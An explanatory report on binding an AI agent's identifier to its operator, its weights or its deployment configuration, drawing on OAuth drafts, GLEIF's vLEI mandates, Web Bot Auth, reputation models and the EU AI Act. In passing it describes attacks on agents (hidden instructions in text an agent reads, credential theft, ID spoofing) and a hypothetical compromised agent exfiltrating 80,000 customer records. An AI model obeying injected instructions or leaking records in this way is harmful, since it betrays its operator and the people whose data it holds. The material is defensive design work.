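# Binding an AI agent's identity to its operator, its model weights or its deployment configuration

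## The parts of an AI agent and what an identifier can be bound to

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses its own steps towards a goal and uses software tools to carry them out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in its guide *Trustworthy agents in practice* in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. These agents now deal with firms and people who had no part in building them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700 percent.

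A counterparty, the person, firm or agent that deals with an AI agent, needs to be able to recognize the agent and find out about it, though how much it needs to know varies with the dealing. An identifier serves that purpose, as a tail number does for an aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, which is a single object with one owner at a time, an agent is made of parts that different companies control and change at different speeds, so the identifier's designer has to choose which parts to bind it to.

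### One agent, taken apart

Suppose a wholesaler runs a purchasing agent that has ordered stock from one supplier for a year. The wholesaler is the agent's operator, the organization that runs it and is responsible for it. The wholesaler rents access to the agent's model from the model's developer, the AI company that trained it. The supplier is the counterparty.

An order starts when an item runs low. The scaffold (or harness), which is the ordinary software around the model, collects the text that the model will read. This includes the system prompt, which holds the wholesaler's standing instructions, such as a rule to ask a manager about any order above a certain sum. The scaffold sends the text to the model, which consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model outputs more text, and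 some of it is a tool call, a request in a set format to look up a price or place an order. The scaffold checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

The model retains nothing between calls. The scaffold stores what the agent has learned about this supplier over the year, such as which delivery days work, in memory files and feeds them back to the model. All of this happens in a running process, which is one execution of the software on a particular machine. The process may also have access to a signing key, a secret number it uses to mark its messages so that the supplier can check their origin.

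*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, defines the same parts formally. At time *t*, an agent consists of weights θ<sub>t</sub> and a scaffold Σ<sub>t</sub>, which contains prompts *p*<sub>t</sub>, memory *m*<sub>t</sub>, tools *T*<sub>t</sub> and control logic *g*<sub>t</sub>, such as routing and safety constraints. The agent's behavior depends jointly on θ<sub>t</sub> and Σ<sub>t</sub>. Each of these parts can change over time, which makes it harder to bind an identifier to them.

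The word "scaffold" has broader and narrower senses. The survey counts prompts and tools as part of the scaffold, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, includes the system prompt and all other fixed code. In the narrower sense, the scaffold is only the software that plans steps, calls tools and manages memory. The deployment configuration then consists of the model, system prompt, tools, scaffold, settings and safeguards.

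Different parties control these parts, and the rates of change differ widely.

| Part | Who controls it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; also the operator, if it trains the model further or hosts its own copy | With a new model release or further training |
| System prompt | The operator | At any time, by an edit to a text file |
| Tools | The operator selects them; outside firms often write and update them | Whenever either side makes a change |
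| Scaffold | The operator, or the vendor whose product it uses | With each software update |
| Memory | The operator, though the agent's own work fills it | With almost every task |
| Running process | The operator or its cloud host | With every restart; many copies can run at once |
| Signing key | The operator, or a service that manages keys for it | On a schedule, or after a theft |
| Operator | Its owners | Rarely, through a sale, merger or closure |

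Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the interface through which customers' software calls its models, lists four successive versions of the Flash model in less than four months of 2026: 3.5 on May 19, 3.6 on July 21, 3.7 on August 13 and 3.8 on September 2. A developer can also change parts of an agent that appear to belong to the operator. In July Google deprecated three settings that control how a model samples its output. In September it replaced its ready-made Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had new parameter names and edited files by line range instead of rewriting them whole. The old version was due to shut down 18 days later.

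The operator can change much of an agent without changing the model. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) divides an agent's runtime into eight layers, one of which is the choice of model. The others cover the routing of calls to models, prompt assembly, tools, permissions, control of the loop, stored state, and the interfaces through which people start or interrupt the agent. Liu notes that staff who know the business can review an agent's behavior and update it by editing a file, without retraining.

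### Four changes to the purchasing agent

After its first year with the supplier, the purchasing agent goes through four changes.

- Change A: the developer updates the model behind an unchanged name.
- Change B: the wholesaler fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model further, for instance on past orders, so that its weights change.
- Change C: the wholesaler swaps in a cheaper model.
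- Change D: the wholesaler edits the system prompt and adds a payment tool, so that the agent can pay invoices as well as place orders.

Change A is routine. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was now automatically sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash, a model then eight weeks old, to gemini-3.8-flash. Yet Google's guide to its model names gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example of a stable version, the kind that usually doesn't change and that most production software should use. Aliases ending in "latest" are designed to switch to the new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email. The wholesaler might read that email, but the supplier would have no reason to receive it.

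Change C can be almost as hard to notice. Liu recommends that institutions build agents whose model can be swapped for another vendor's without re-engineering the rest, which is sensible protection against a vendor that raises prices or closes a product. In an agent built this way, replacing the model may take only a one-line edit to a settings file. Change D leaves the weights unchanged but lets the agent move money. In the survey's notation, A, B and C alter θ, while D alters *p* and *T*.

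### Identifiers, signatures and anchors

The *Glossary* of digital identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to only one entity in a given context. The entity can be a person, a device or a single session. An attribute is a characteristic that someone ascribes to the entity. The purchasing agent's identifier might be a string such as "buyer-4471", and the agent's attributes might include the wholesaler's name, the model version and a spending limit.

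An anchor is what a designer binds the identifier to, so that changing the anchor breaks or updates the identifier. The same fact can be an attribute or an anchor. If the model version is an attribute, buyer-4471 remains in force after change A, but someone has to correct an entry in its record. If the model is the anchor, buyer-4471 no longer fits the agent after the update, and the supplier gets an identifier it has never seen.

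Designers make the binding with two cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length, from a one-line prompt to many gigabytes of weights, into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. NIST's *hash function* entry likens the hash to a fingerprint of the file. The hash depends on the file's entire contents, so in practice changing a single weight produces a different hash.

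A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs the data with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the data has not changed since. A certificate links a public key to its holder's name, and is signed by a certificate authority, a body that others trust to confirm that link.

A credential is a signed statement about the agent that others can check. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines three roles: an issuer who makes the claims, a holder who keeps and presents them, and a verifier who checks them. An auditor might issue a credential stating that the purchasing agent passed a security test; the wholesaler would hold it and the supplier would verify it. Verification establishes that the statement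 is authentic and current. Sporny and colleagues point out that it does not establish that the statement is true, so the verifier has to decide whether to believe the issuer.

A signature on a purchase order similarly tells the supplier only that someone with the wholesaler's key signed the order, not which model or prompt produced it. To learn that, the supplier would need something like attestation, which is evidence of which software is running on a machine, usually signed by the hardware. In many firms, even the key identifies very little. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 percent of organizations run their agents on shared API keys (secret strings that grant access to a service), while only 21.9 percent treat agents as independent identities.

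### IDs for single instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching IDs to instances, which are much smaller units than a model or a product. They define an instance by a user and a history of interaction, so one chat session with ChatGPT is an instance. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same system can behave quite differently if the users give different instructions, an attacker hijacks one session, or one malfunctions. Existing labels do not identify instances. A user account only separates one user's activity from another's, an API token does not identify its user across different services, and any attacker can copy the name that a program sends with its requests.

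An ID in this proposal is a container for an identifier and a set of attributes, or links to them. The attributes can include past incidents, test results, the system prompt, external memory, and the other instances that the identified instance created or came from. The identifier has the form *system_identifier:instance_identifier*, where a system is a model plus the software that runs it. All instances of a system share the first part. The system identifier should change if the underlying model changes, and a fine-tuned system should get a new identifier with a link to the original.

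The instance half of the ID depends on the conversation's history. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved session keep its ID when the user reloads it. Two branches of the same conversation would get separate IDs, each linked to the ancestor, and an instance that combines several others would get a new ID linked to each of them.

Under these rules, the purchasing agent gets a new system identifier after changes A, B and C, but the rules do not settle D. The proposal treats the system prompt as an attribute of the instance, which suggests that editing the prompt would change the record but not the system identifier. A payment tool, however, could count as part of the system's software. The instance is also modelled on a chat session, so it is an awkward unit for a year of trade. Its working definition does not cover memory, which this agent carries from each session into the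 next.

It is also unclear who should issue the ID. Chan and colleagues mainly have in mind companies that run AI systems for users, such as OpenAI or Microsoft. If a customer builds its own system on top of a hosted one, as the wholesaler does, they propose that the customer link to the host's ID or copy that ID's information into its own. They leave a closer study of such chains to future work.

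The supplier can trust an ID only if the ID that arrives is the one its author created, the stated author is the real author, the ID corresponds to the instance the supplier is dealing with, and the supplier trusts the author. Each of the first three conditions has a matching attack, and an ID counts as verifiable if it withstands all three.

In tampering, someone intercepts the wholesaler's ID in transit and changes it, for example by raising the spending limit. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, already guards against this. In ID spoofing, a fraudster creates a new ID and passes it off as the wholesaler's. A digital signature prevents this because the fraudster lacks the private key. In instance spoofing, the fraudster copies a genuine ID, along with its valid signature, and presents it with a different agent. A signature alone does not stop this, so Chan and colleagues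 suggest cryptographically binding the ID to each output. They point to C2PA, a standard that does this for claims about where a piece of content came from.

These defences are designed to stop attackers, but the developer and the operator make changes A to D. They have no need to forge anything, so every signature could be valid while the ID describes an earlier version of the agent. Chan and colleagues treat the accuracy of attributes as out of scope, but they give an example of inaccuracy. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the public document on its capabilities and risks.

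### Four kinds of non-human identity

Otsuka and colleagues start from existing identity technology. They distinguish four things people mean by an AI agent's identity, and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions.

| Kind | What it identifies | Typical artifact | How long it lasts | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, architecture and training history | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining | The model that the wholesaler rents |
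| Agent | A configured deployment: system prompt, persona, tools | Agent card, hash of the system prompt | A session or task | The wholesaler's own set-up |
| Workload | A running process, container or service | Short-lived certificate or token | While the process runs | The process that placed Tuesday's order |
| Delegated | Authority that a person or organization has granted | Access token | As long as the grant | The wholesaler's permission to buy on its behalf |

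Two deployments of the same weights have the same model identity even if they behave differently, so the wholesaler's agent shares its model identity with every other customer's agent on that model. Most identity-related weaknesses arise at the agent level, according to Otsuka and colleagues. An attacker can slip instructions into text that the agent reads, steal its credentials or abuse its tools without changing the model. Workload identity is the best developed technically, and it lets a data center tell apart thousands of simultaneous copies of one agent. It establishes that a trusted process is at the other end of a connection, but doesn't guarantee what that process will do.

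Delegated identity differs in kind from the other three, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a grant of authority that traces back to someone with legal standing. If the purchasing agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second grant should ideally be narrower than the first, and never wider.

### Three anchors

A supplier has little to recognize a year later if it dealt with a process that ended once the order was sent, or with a single chat session. Hadfield and colleagues want agent IDs to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and for agents that people copy, split or merge. An identifier for a lasting business relationship therefore needs to be bound to something that lasts longer than a single run.

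A designer can bind an agent's identifier to one of three main things: the operator, the exact weights or the full deployment configuration. The operator is the person or organization legally responsible for the agent. Binding to the weights uses a hash of the files that contain them. Binding to the deployment configuration uses a manifest, which is a signed list of the agent's components with a hash or version for each. In the running example, the wholesaler remains the operator throughout, the weights differ after changes A, B and C, and the deployment configuration differs after all four changes.

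## Deciding what the other party needs to know

By choosing an anchor, a designer decides which changes the counterparty will notice. Which changes matter depends on what the counterparty wants to know. The purchasing agent's supplier has two separate questions: who will answer for the agent if an order goes wrong, and what the agent is likely to do next.

A party dealing with an AI agent may need to know who is accountable for it or how it is likely to behave, and knowing one gives little help with the other. A supplier that has a wholesaler's registered name and address could collect a debt, but it would not know that the wholesaler had replaced its agent's model the night before. With a hash of the weights, the supplier could look up how the model did in safety tests, but it would not know who owes the money. Chan and colleagues give both reasons for wanting IDs. Without them, an investigator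 may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and a party may skip precautions such as reviewing a system's actions because it does not know the system is unusually easy to attack.

### Three dealings

Suppose the purchasing agent orders forty boxes of printer paper, pays at once, and has the right to return them. If the order is a mistake, the supplier takes the boxes back and pays some handling costs. It needs to know which account to refund and perhaps whom to bill for the freight. A cleared payment provides most of that information, and the agent's future behavior hardly matters.

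Now suppose the agent asks for $200,000 of stock on 60 days' credit. The supplier needs to know which company will owe the money, whether that company can pay, and whether it has authorized the agent to borrow. These are all questions about the operator. The agent's behavior matters less, because an absurd order is mainly the wholesaler's problem if the wholesaler is bound by what its agent orders.

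A hospital deciding whether to let an outside agent read patient records still wants someone to hold responsible, but compensation does not make leaked records private again. The hospital therefore mainly needs to predict where the agent will send data and whether it would obey an instruction hidden in a document.

In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness describes a hypothetical breach in which an agent acting for an employee named Alice copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. Alice had approved the access, the software was registered, and the request passed every check. The logs record Alice and the software, but not which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the request. McGuinness proposes identifying each copy and the copy that started it, so that the vendor could shut off the compromised one and leave the rest running. McGuinness writes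 that this would make the breach attributable but would not prevent it.

Some interactions with an agent don't require identifying it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and also lists serving agents more efficiently, separating legitimate requests from malicious ones, and protecting business models that depend on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require very different information, and for some of them, Flanagan adds, "You may not even need to identify it." A shop that wants to send agents a plain price list instead of a decorated web page only has to know that the visitor is an agent. A service can also check that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where an agent makes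 financial transactions or contacts real people, and they would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a cap on requests.

### Software or one running copy

Engineers who write internet standards have run into the related problem that their existing identifiers are vague about what they identify. Two working groups of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) held a joint session at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. One maintains OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. The other, WIMSE, works on the identity of running processes.

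In OAuth, an app is called a "client" and is identified by a client_id. Flanagan reports that the session discussed the assumptions behind this identifier, and concedes that the standards community has not always been precise about whether it refers to a piece of software or one particular instance of it. This ambiguity is a bigger problem with agents. If an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, it is unclear what the service receiving the subagent's request needs to know about the subagent. Flanagan argues that not everyone in a transaction needs every fact about it, and that knowing which software sent a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it.

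The ambiguity predates agents. McGuinness points out that Microsoft's Office programs use a small set of client registrations across millions of devices, so the same client_id can appear on one employee's laptop and another's phone. A registration that has existed for years may also cover a running copy of an agent that started 90 seconds ago.

The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) would give every running agent its own identifier alongside the client_id. An attester, usually the platform that runs the agent, issues the identifier and can also state which model the agent mainly uses. If that model changes, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent can obtain further access, but the agent keeps its identifier. Sending an occasional operation to a different model does not count as a change. The model is therefore an optional attribute in this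 design. Change C, the swap to a cheaper model, would lead to a corrected record. Change A could go unnoticed if the attester just copied the model's name from a settings file, because the name stays the same.

This is one person's draft. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that the proposals before the OAuth group differ in maturity and that discussing one does not make it a standard.

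The supplier has traded for a year with the wholesaler, not with a piece of software or a running copy of one, so neither reading of "client" quite fits.

### Five tests for an anchor

A designer can judge any anchor by whether it persists, whether it changes when the agent's behavior does, whether a counterparty can check it, what it costs, and what it reveals.

An anchor persists if it outlasts the dealings that depend on it. Cryptographic keys make poor persistent anchors because careful operators replace them regularly. A participant in an OAuth meeting objected that many systems need both a stable, long-lived identifier and key rotation, which is impossible if the key is the identifier (minutes published by the IETF, 2025). McGuinness avoids this conflict by forbidding attesters to derive an agent's identifier from its key.

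An anchor should also change when the agent's behavior changes, and ideally only then. The wholesaler's name fails this test because it stays the same after change D, even though the agent can now move money. A hash of the weights can fail it by changing when nobody could tell the old and new models apart in use. How much each kind of change affects behavior has to be measured, which is covered later. This test conflicts with persistence, since nobody can detect a change from an identifier that stays the same through every change. A counterparty that wants both accountability and prediction may need more than one anchor.

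Whether a counterparty can check an anchor depends largely on who vouches for it. McGuinness's draft separates three cases: a platform vouches for its own agents, evidence from secure hardware supports the claim, or an independent party makes the claim. The draft forbids a platform from presenting its own word as either of the other two, which are stronger. A supplier that accepts the platform's word is relying on the platform's honesty and record-keeping.

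Identifiers should be easy for honest operators to keep and hard for cheats to replace. McGuinness calculates that if every running copy had to register as a separate client, a thousand agents that each start five subagents a day would generate about 1.8 million registrations a year. A draft by Drake for an agent identity registry, published through the IETF, would deliberately make new identities scarce. In its stricter tiers, each identity requires its own piece of hardware, certified by the manufacturer. A fraudster would have to buy a new device for each new identity, but a small firm that wanted ten honest agents would also have to buy ten devices.

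Finally, an anchor can reveal too much. A hospital might reasonably want to inspect an agent's system prompt for malicious instructions, but Chan and colleagues note that the prompt may also contain sensitive information about the user. They suggest disclosing some attributes only to certain parties, but admit that it is hard to stop a recipient from passing them on. Even if an identifier contains no personal data, services that share it could combine their records to reconstruct the activity of the person behind the agent.

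### Reputation and who bears it

The supplier has a year of clean orders to go on, and this record can matter in two ways. It may signal quality, since an agent that has ordered correctly 200 times is probably well built, and this helps the supplier predict how it will perform. It may also motivate good conduct, since a wholesaler with a good name has a reason not to ruin it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) draws this distinction. The motive depends on accountability, because it requires someone who loses by misconduct and cannot easily abandon the record.

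Friedman and Resnick modeled what happens when people can abandon their identifiers. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full history of each identifier, but not who is behind it.

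If identifiers are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and everyone cooperates apart from the occasional mistake. The average payoff is then close to 1. If identifiers are free to replace, a player can cheat, take a new identifier and come back as an innocent newcomer. Cooperation can survive this, but only if newcomers "pay their dues": established players defect against them some of the time, so that starting again is unattractive. In a large population with rare mistakes, the best achievable average payoff is

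1 − α/(2 − α).

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, and if a quarter leave, it is about 0.86. The loss grows with turnover, so a market of short-lived agents would lose more. It also falls first on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The dues are familiar in trade, where new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a seller may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping.

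A fee for identifiers large enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poor honest players. A bond that players forfeit for bad behavior needs some authority to judge the behavior. Friedman and Resnick preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each person at most one per community, using a cryptographic method that hides from the intermediary which identifier it has signed. A player who uses one is committed to its record, and full cooperation becomes possible again without real names. With AI agents, the limit would have to apply to operators, because one identifier per agent would achieve little if an operator could start another agent at any time.

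Pseudonyms that are easy to create are already common among agents' software. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes a widely used OAuth extension that lets a client register itself on the spot with a server it has never contacted before. The client supplies its own name and logo, needs no credentials, and receives a client_id. The server has no real link to the client's developer. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) proposes using a web address as the client_id instead and publishing the client's details at that address. Control of the domain then becomes a signal of trust. Anyone can buy a new domain for a few dollars, but a firm that has used the same one for ten years has a reputation to lose.

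Kreps (1990) argued in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* that a reputation can belong to a firm rather than a person, even if everyone in the firm is there for a short time. Each owner buys the firm's name from the previous one and hopes to sell it to the next. The name sells for a good price only while customers trust it, so an owner who is about to leave still has a reason to behave well.

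This works less well when customers cannot see that the owner has changed. In the model in Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999), a firm's name is its only asset and changes of ownership are hidden. A market in names then always arises, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. Customers can still learn something from a name, but less than they could if it never changed hands. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), Tadelis finds that a name's price rises after a success and falls after a failure, so the record keeps some value. Whether the trade in names improves conduct is disputed. Filipovich (2000) studied several model economies with a finite number of generations and found that the trade did not improve outcomes and could worsen them.

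An agent's identifier, like a firm's name, can keep its reputation after what is behind it has changed. If the wholesaler can replace the model behind "buyer-4471" without telling anyone, the supplier will keep trusting the agent because of a different model's record.

If the supplier wants the agent's identity tied to someone with something to lose, the model weights alone are not enough. Their developer may lose customers if the model gets a bad name, but one supplier's complaint will barely matter to a company that serves thousands of operators. Blacklisting the weights would also hurt every other firm that rents the same model. And anyone who holds a copy of the weights can change one number and get a hash with no history. A deployment configuration has much the same weakness, since the wholesaler could reword a sentence of the system prompt and present a new manifest. For whoever controls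 the files, both identifiers are pseudonyms that are easy to replace, unless they also lead back to someone.

The operator is easier to hold accountable, because the wholesaler can lose its credit terms, its contracts or a lawsuit, and it cannot normally replace itself easily. A dishonest wholesaler might set up a new company, but that is slower and more expensive than editing a file. Even when the wholesaler is honest, its good name gives the supplier reason to expect compensation and some reason to expect care in choosing models, but only weak evidence about a model the wholesaler installed yesterday.

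### What an unseen change does to a record

A small calculation shows roughly how much a hidden change can matter. Suppose each agent has a fixed chance of failing in any deal, and this rate varies between agents. Before its first deal with the purchasing agent, the supplier knows only how failure rates are spread across agents. Suppose they follow a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, with parameters 1 and 19. Its mean is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent.

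Each failure adds one to the first parameter of this distribution, and each clean deal adds one to the second. After 200 clean deals the distribution is Beta(1, 219), and the estimated chance that the next deal fails is 1/220, or 0.45 percent.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that, since the last deal, someone has changed the agent in a way that draws its failure rate afresh from the general population. The supplier cannot see whether this has happened. Its estimate becomes

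0.7 × 1/220 + 0.3 × 1/20 = 1/55, or about 1.8 percent,

which is four times as high. Nearly all of the new estimate comes from the 30 percent chance of a change. The table gives the expected loss on a $10,000 order if a failure costs the supplier the whole sum.

| What the supplier knows | Estimated failure rate | Expected loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not changed | 0.45% | $45 |
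| There is a 30% chance that it has changed | 1.8% | $182 |
| The agent has changed | 5% | $500 |

If the supplier makes $100 on such an order, it should accept in the top row and refuse in the other two. Without further information, the supplier would need 62 more clean deals to bring the estimate back to 0.45 percent. A wholesaler that has not changed its agent therefore has good reason to want an anchor that lets it prove this, because otherwise the supplier may refuse its orders on account of changes that other operators make in secret.

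The numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It treats a changed agent as if it were a random one, but the new version will often resemble the old one because they share a prompt, tools and an operator. That makes 1.8 percent too pessimistic for a routine update. It may be too optimistic if the identifier was sold to someone who wants to exploit its record. The model also assumes that all failures are equally serious and that past deals resemble the next one. A fraudster could place 200 small orders honestly and default on the first large one, and an agent with a perfect record of buying paper has not shown that it can handle a credit line. The calculation also leaves out compensation. If the wholesaler reliably makes good on its agent's mistakes, the supplier can accept a 1.8 percent failure rate on printer paper. Compensation would not protect the hospital in the same way, because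 no payment would undo the leak.

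## Binding the identifier to the responsible operator

If one of the purchasing agent's orders goes wrong, the supplier's claim is against the wholesaler, so the most direct option is to bind the agent's identifier to the wholesaler. To do this, someone has to confirm that the wholesaler exists, give it a credential that nobody else can present, and have one of its officers sign a statement of what the agent may do. The supplier must be able to check all of this before it accepts an order.

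The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) has a detailed plan for this. The nonprofit runs a worldwide register of companies and other organizations, each with a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), that banks and financial regulators already use. The register has more than 3.4 million entities, according to *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* by GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026). LEIs are public, so anyone can copy one. An organization can prove that a code is its own with a credential called the verifiable LEI (vLEI). GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending the vLEI to AI agents.

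### From the company register to a signed mandate

The wholesaler gets an LEI and then hires a Qualified vLEI Issuer, a firm that GLEIF has accredited to issue the credentials. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the issuer to first confirm that its contact at the wholesaler has authority to sign for the company. That person names the representatives who will control the credential, ideally three or more. If there is more than one representative, two must sign before anyone can use the credential, so a single rogue employee cannot activate it.

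Each representative proves their identity to a NIST standard or with a national digital identity such as Singapore's SingPass. They also join a live video meeting with the issuer's staff, with no filters or avatars. During the meeting, the issuer sends a message unique to that session, and each representative signs it with their private key, which shows that the person on screen controls the key. Two of the issuer's staff then sign the credential, the representatives sign to accept it, and GLEIF lists it on the wholesaler's public page.

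In this system, the wholesaler keeps the same identifier when its keys change. A signed log records every key change, so anyone can follow the identifier from an old key to a new one. This avoids the conflict between stable identifiers and regular key replacement that came up in the OAuth meeting.

Another credential ties a named person to an official role, such as chief financial officer. Under GLEIF's proposal, the officer would then issue the agent a new credential, the Agent Mandate Credential, setting out which actions it may take, with whom, up to what amount and for how long. In GLEIF's example, a finance chief authorizes a treasury agent to move money between currencies up to a set limit. The purchasing agent's mandate might cover stock orders from one supplier, up to $20,000 each, until the end of the year.

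The agent would send the whole chain of credentials with each order. The supplier would trace the chain back to the wholesaler's LEI, verify every signature, check that nobody had revoked a credential, and compare the order with the mandate's limits and dates. In GLEIF's example, a payment provider makes these checks and keeps its account credentials to itself, so the agent never holds a bank password.

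A supplier cannot check every limit by reading the mandate. GLEIF separates a mandate's document, which is fixed when the officer signs it, from its state, such as how much of a limit the agent has already used. If the wholesaler set a limit of $50,000 a month across all suppliers, each supplier could read the limit but not the running total. Someone would have to keep that total and check it before each order. GLEIF leaves open whether this should be the buyer's bank, the payment network, the buyer itself or some other firm.

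Checking also takes time. GLEIF estimates that a verifier can check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it already holds the issuers' current keys and revocation records, but needs several seconds if it must fetch them all. At 28 million transactions a day, checking against stored records would occupy less than one server, while fetching them each time would occupy thousands. Large verifiers will therefore work partly from stored copies, which can be out of date. If a supplier refreshes its copies once a day and the wholesaler cancels an agent's mandate at nine in the morning, the agent might be able to keep ordering until the next day.

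Companies can already get a vLEI, but the mandate for agents is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined the mandate's data format, payment providers have no standard interface for checking it, and nobody has settled whether an agent may pass part of it to a subagent. Early prototypes include YourData's Agent-Anchor, which assigns vLEI identities to a company's agents and which GLEIF (2025) named runner-up in a hackathon.

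### Web Bot Auth and "know your agent"

Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, requires much less of the operator. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the address. The website receiving the request fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. The identifier is the address, so the operator can replace its keys at any time.

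The protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) requires no company register, accredited issuer, or earlier relationship between the two sides. According to the paper, a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at a given address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The protocol has no way to express delegation, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize them.

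An operator could also just list its LEI in the agent's public record. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an individual's draft for a different agent protocol, treats this as a weaker check than a full vLEI credential. A counterparty can look up the code and confirm that the company exists, but the listing shows only that the issuer of the agent's record named that company as the owner. LEIs are public, so a careless or dishonest issuer could name a company that doesn't know the agent exists.

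| Scheme | Identifier | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A web address | The signer holds a key published at that address |
| LEI in the agent's record | A company code | The record's issuer named an existing company as owner |
| vLEI with a mandate | A company code and a chain of credentials | An identified officer of that company gave the agent this authority |

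"Know your agent" is a looser term, modeled on banks' "know your customer" checks on their clients. In a 2025 paper cited by GLEIF, Birch and Hoffart argue that banks will soon need to verify what an agent may do and who gave it that right. They found no standard way to do this. Meanwhile, card networks have built their own systems. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, Microsoft and others, and Mastercard has Agent Pay. According to GLEIF, both networks have processed payments started by agents since December 2025.

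Kech objects that much of this work identifies only a device or a single credential. A hardware key can prove that a particular agent runs on a particular machine, but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. He is right about this gap, though he has an interest in pointing it out because he runs the organization behind the alternative.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

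Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Conventus Law points out that the Act never uses the word "agent". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the article to agents and extend the required disclosure to "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

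This duty falls on the agent's provider. If the wholesaler built the agent for its own use, the wholesaler is the provider; if it bought a finished product, the vendor has to design the disclosure in. (Later modifications can change who counts as the provider.)

The duty in Article 50(1) protects people, so it does not cover calls between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone. If the purchasing agent sends orders straight to the supplier's ordering software and no employee is meant to see the output, the duty does not apply. If it emails a sales clerk about a late delivery, it must disclose that it is an AI and that it acts for the wholesaler. Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will deal with a person, so the Commission tells them to design agents that disclose themselves wherever they are reasonably likely to meet one, including someone who represents a company.

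The disclosure does not have to include proof. The Commission mentions verifiable credentials and the EU's digital identity wallets as good ways to identify an agent, but a plain sentence at the top of the email would probably be enough. A credential in a part of the message that only software reads would probably not be enough by itself, because the Commission rejects machine-readable marks that the person cannot perceive. A fraudster could write the same sentence, so a supplier that intends to rely on the name still has to check it.

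The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission had no basis for requiring it to name anyone.

### A debtor and a lasting record

An identifier bound to the operator gives the supplier someone to claim against. The signed mandate is evidence that the wholesaler authorized the agent, which makes it harder for the wholesaler to disown an order. In many countries a machine cannot act as a company's legal agent, and a responsible human must remain involved. GLEIF suggests that a mandate signed in advance could satisfy that requirement without anyone watching each transaction, but concedes that each country's courts will decide.

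The mandate also protects the wholesaler. If the mandate sets a $20,000 limit and the agent orders $30,000 of stock, a supplier that ships the order has ignored a limit it could have read.

The supplier's record of the wholesaler also survives every change to the model. The supplier should attach this record to the wholesaler's LEI, which stays the same when officers change, and not to the agent's own identifier. GLEIF leans towards creating the agent's identifier under the identifier of the officer who signs the mandate. When that officer leaves, the company would presumably revoke the role credential, and the successor would have to issue a new mandate and perhaps a new agent identifier.

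The LEI would also stay the same if the company were sold, so the company's reputation could pass to a new owner unnoticed. But the register records who owns whom, so a supplier that checks it might notice the change, unlike the customers in Tadelis's model.

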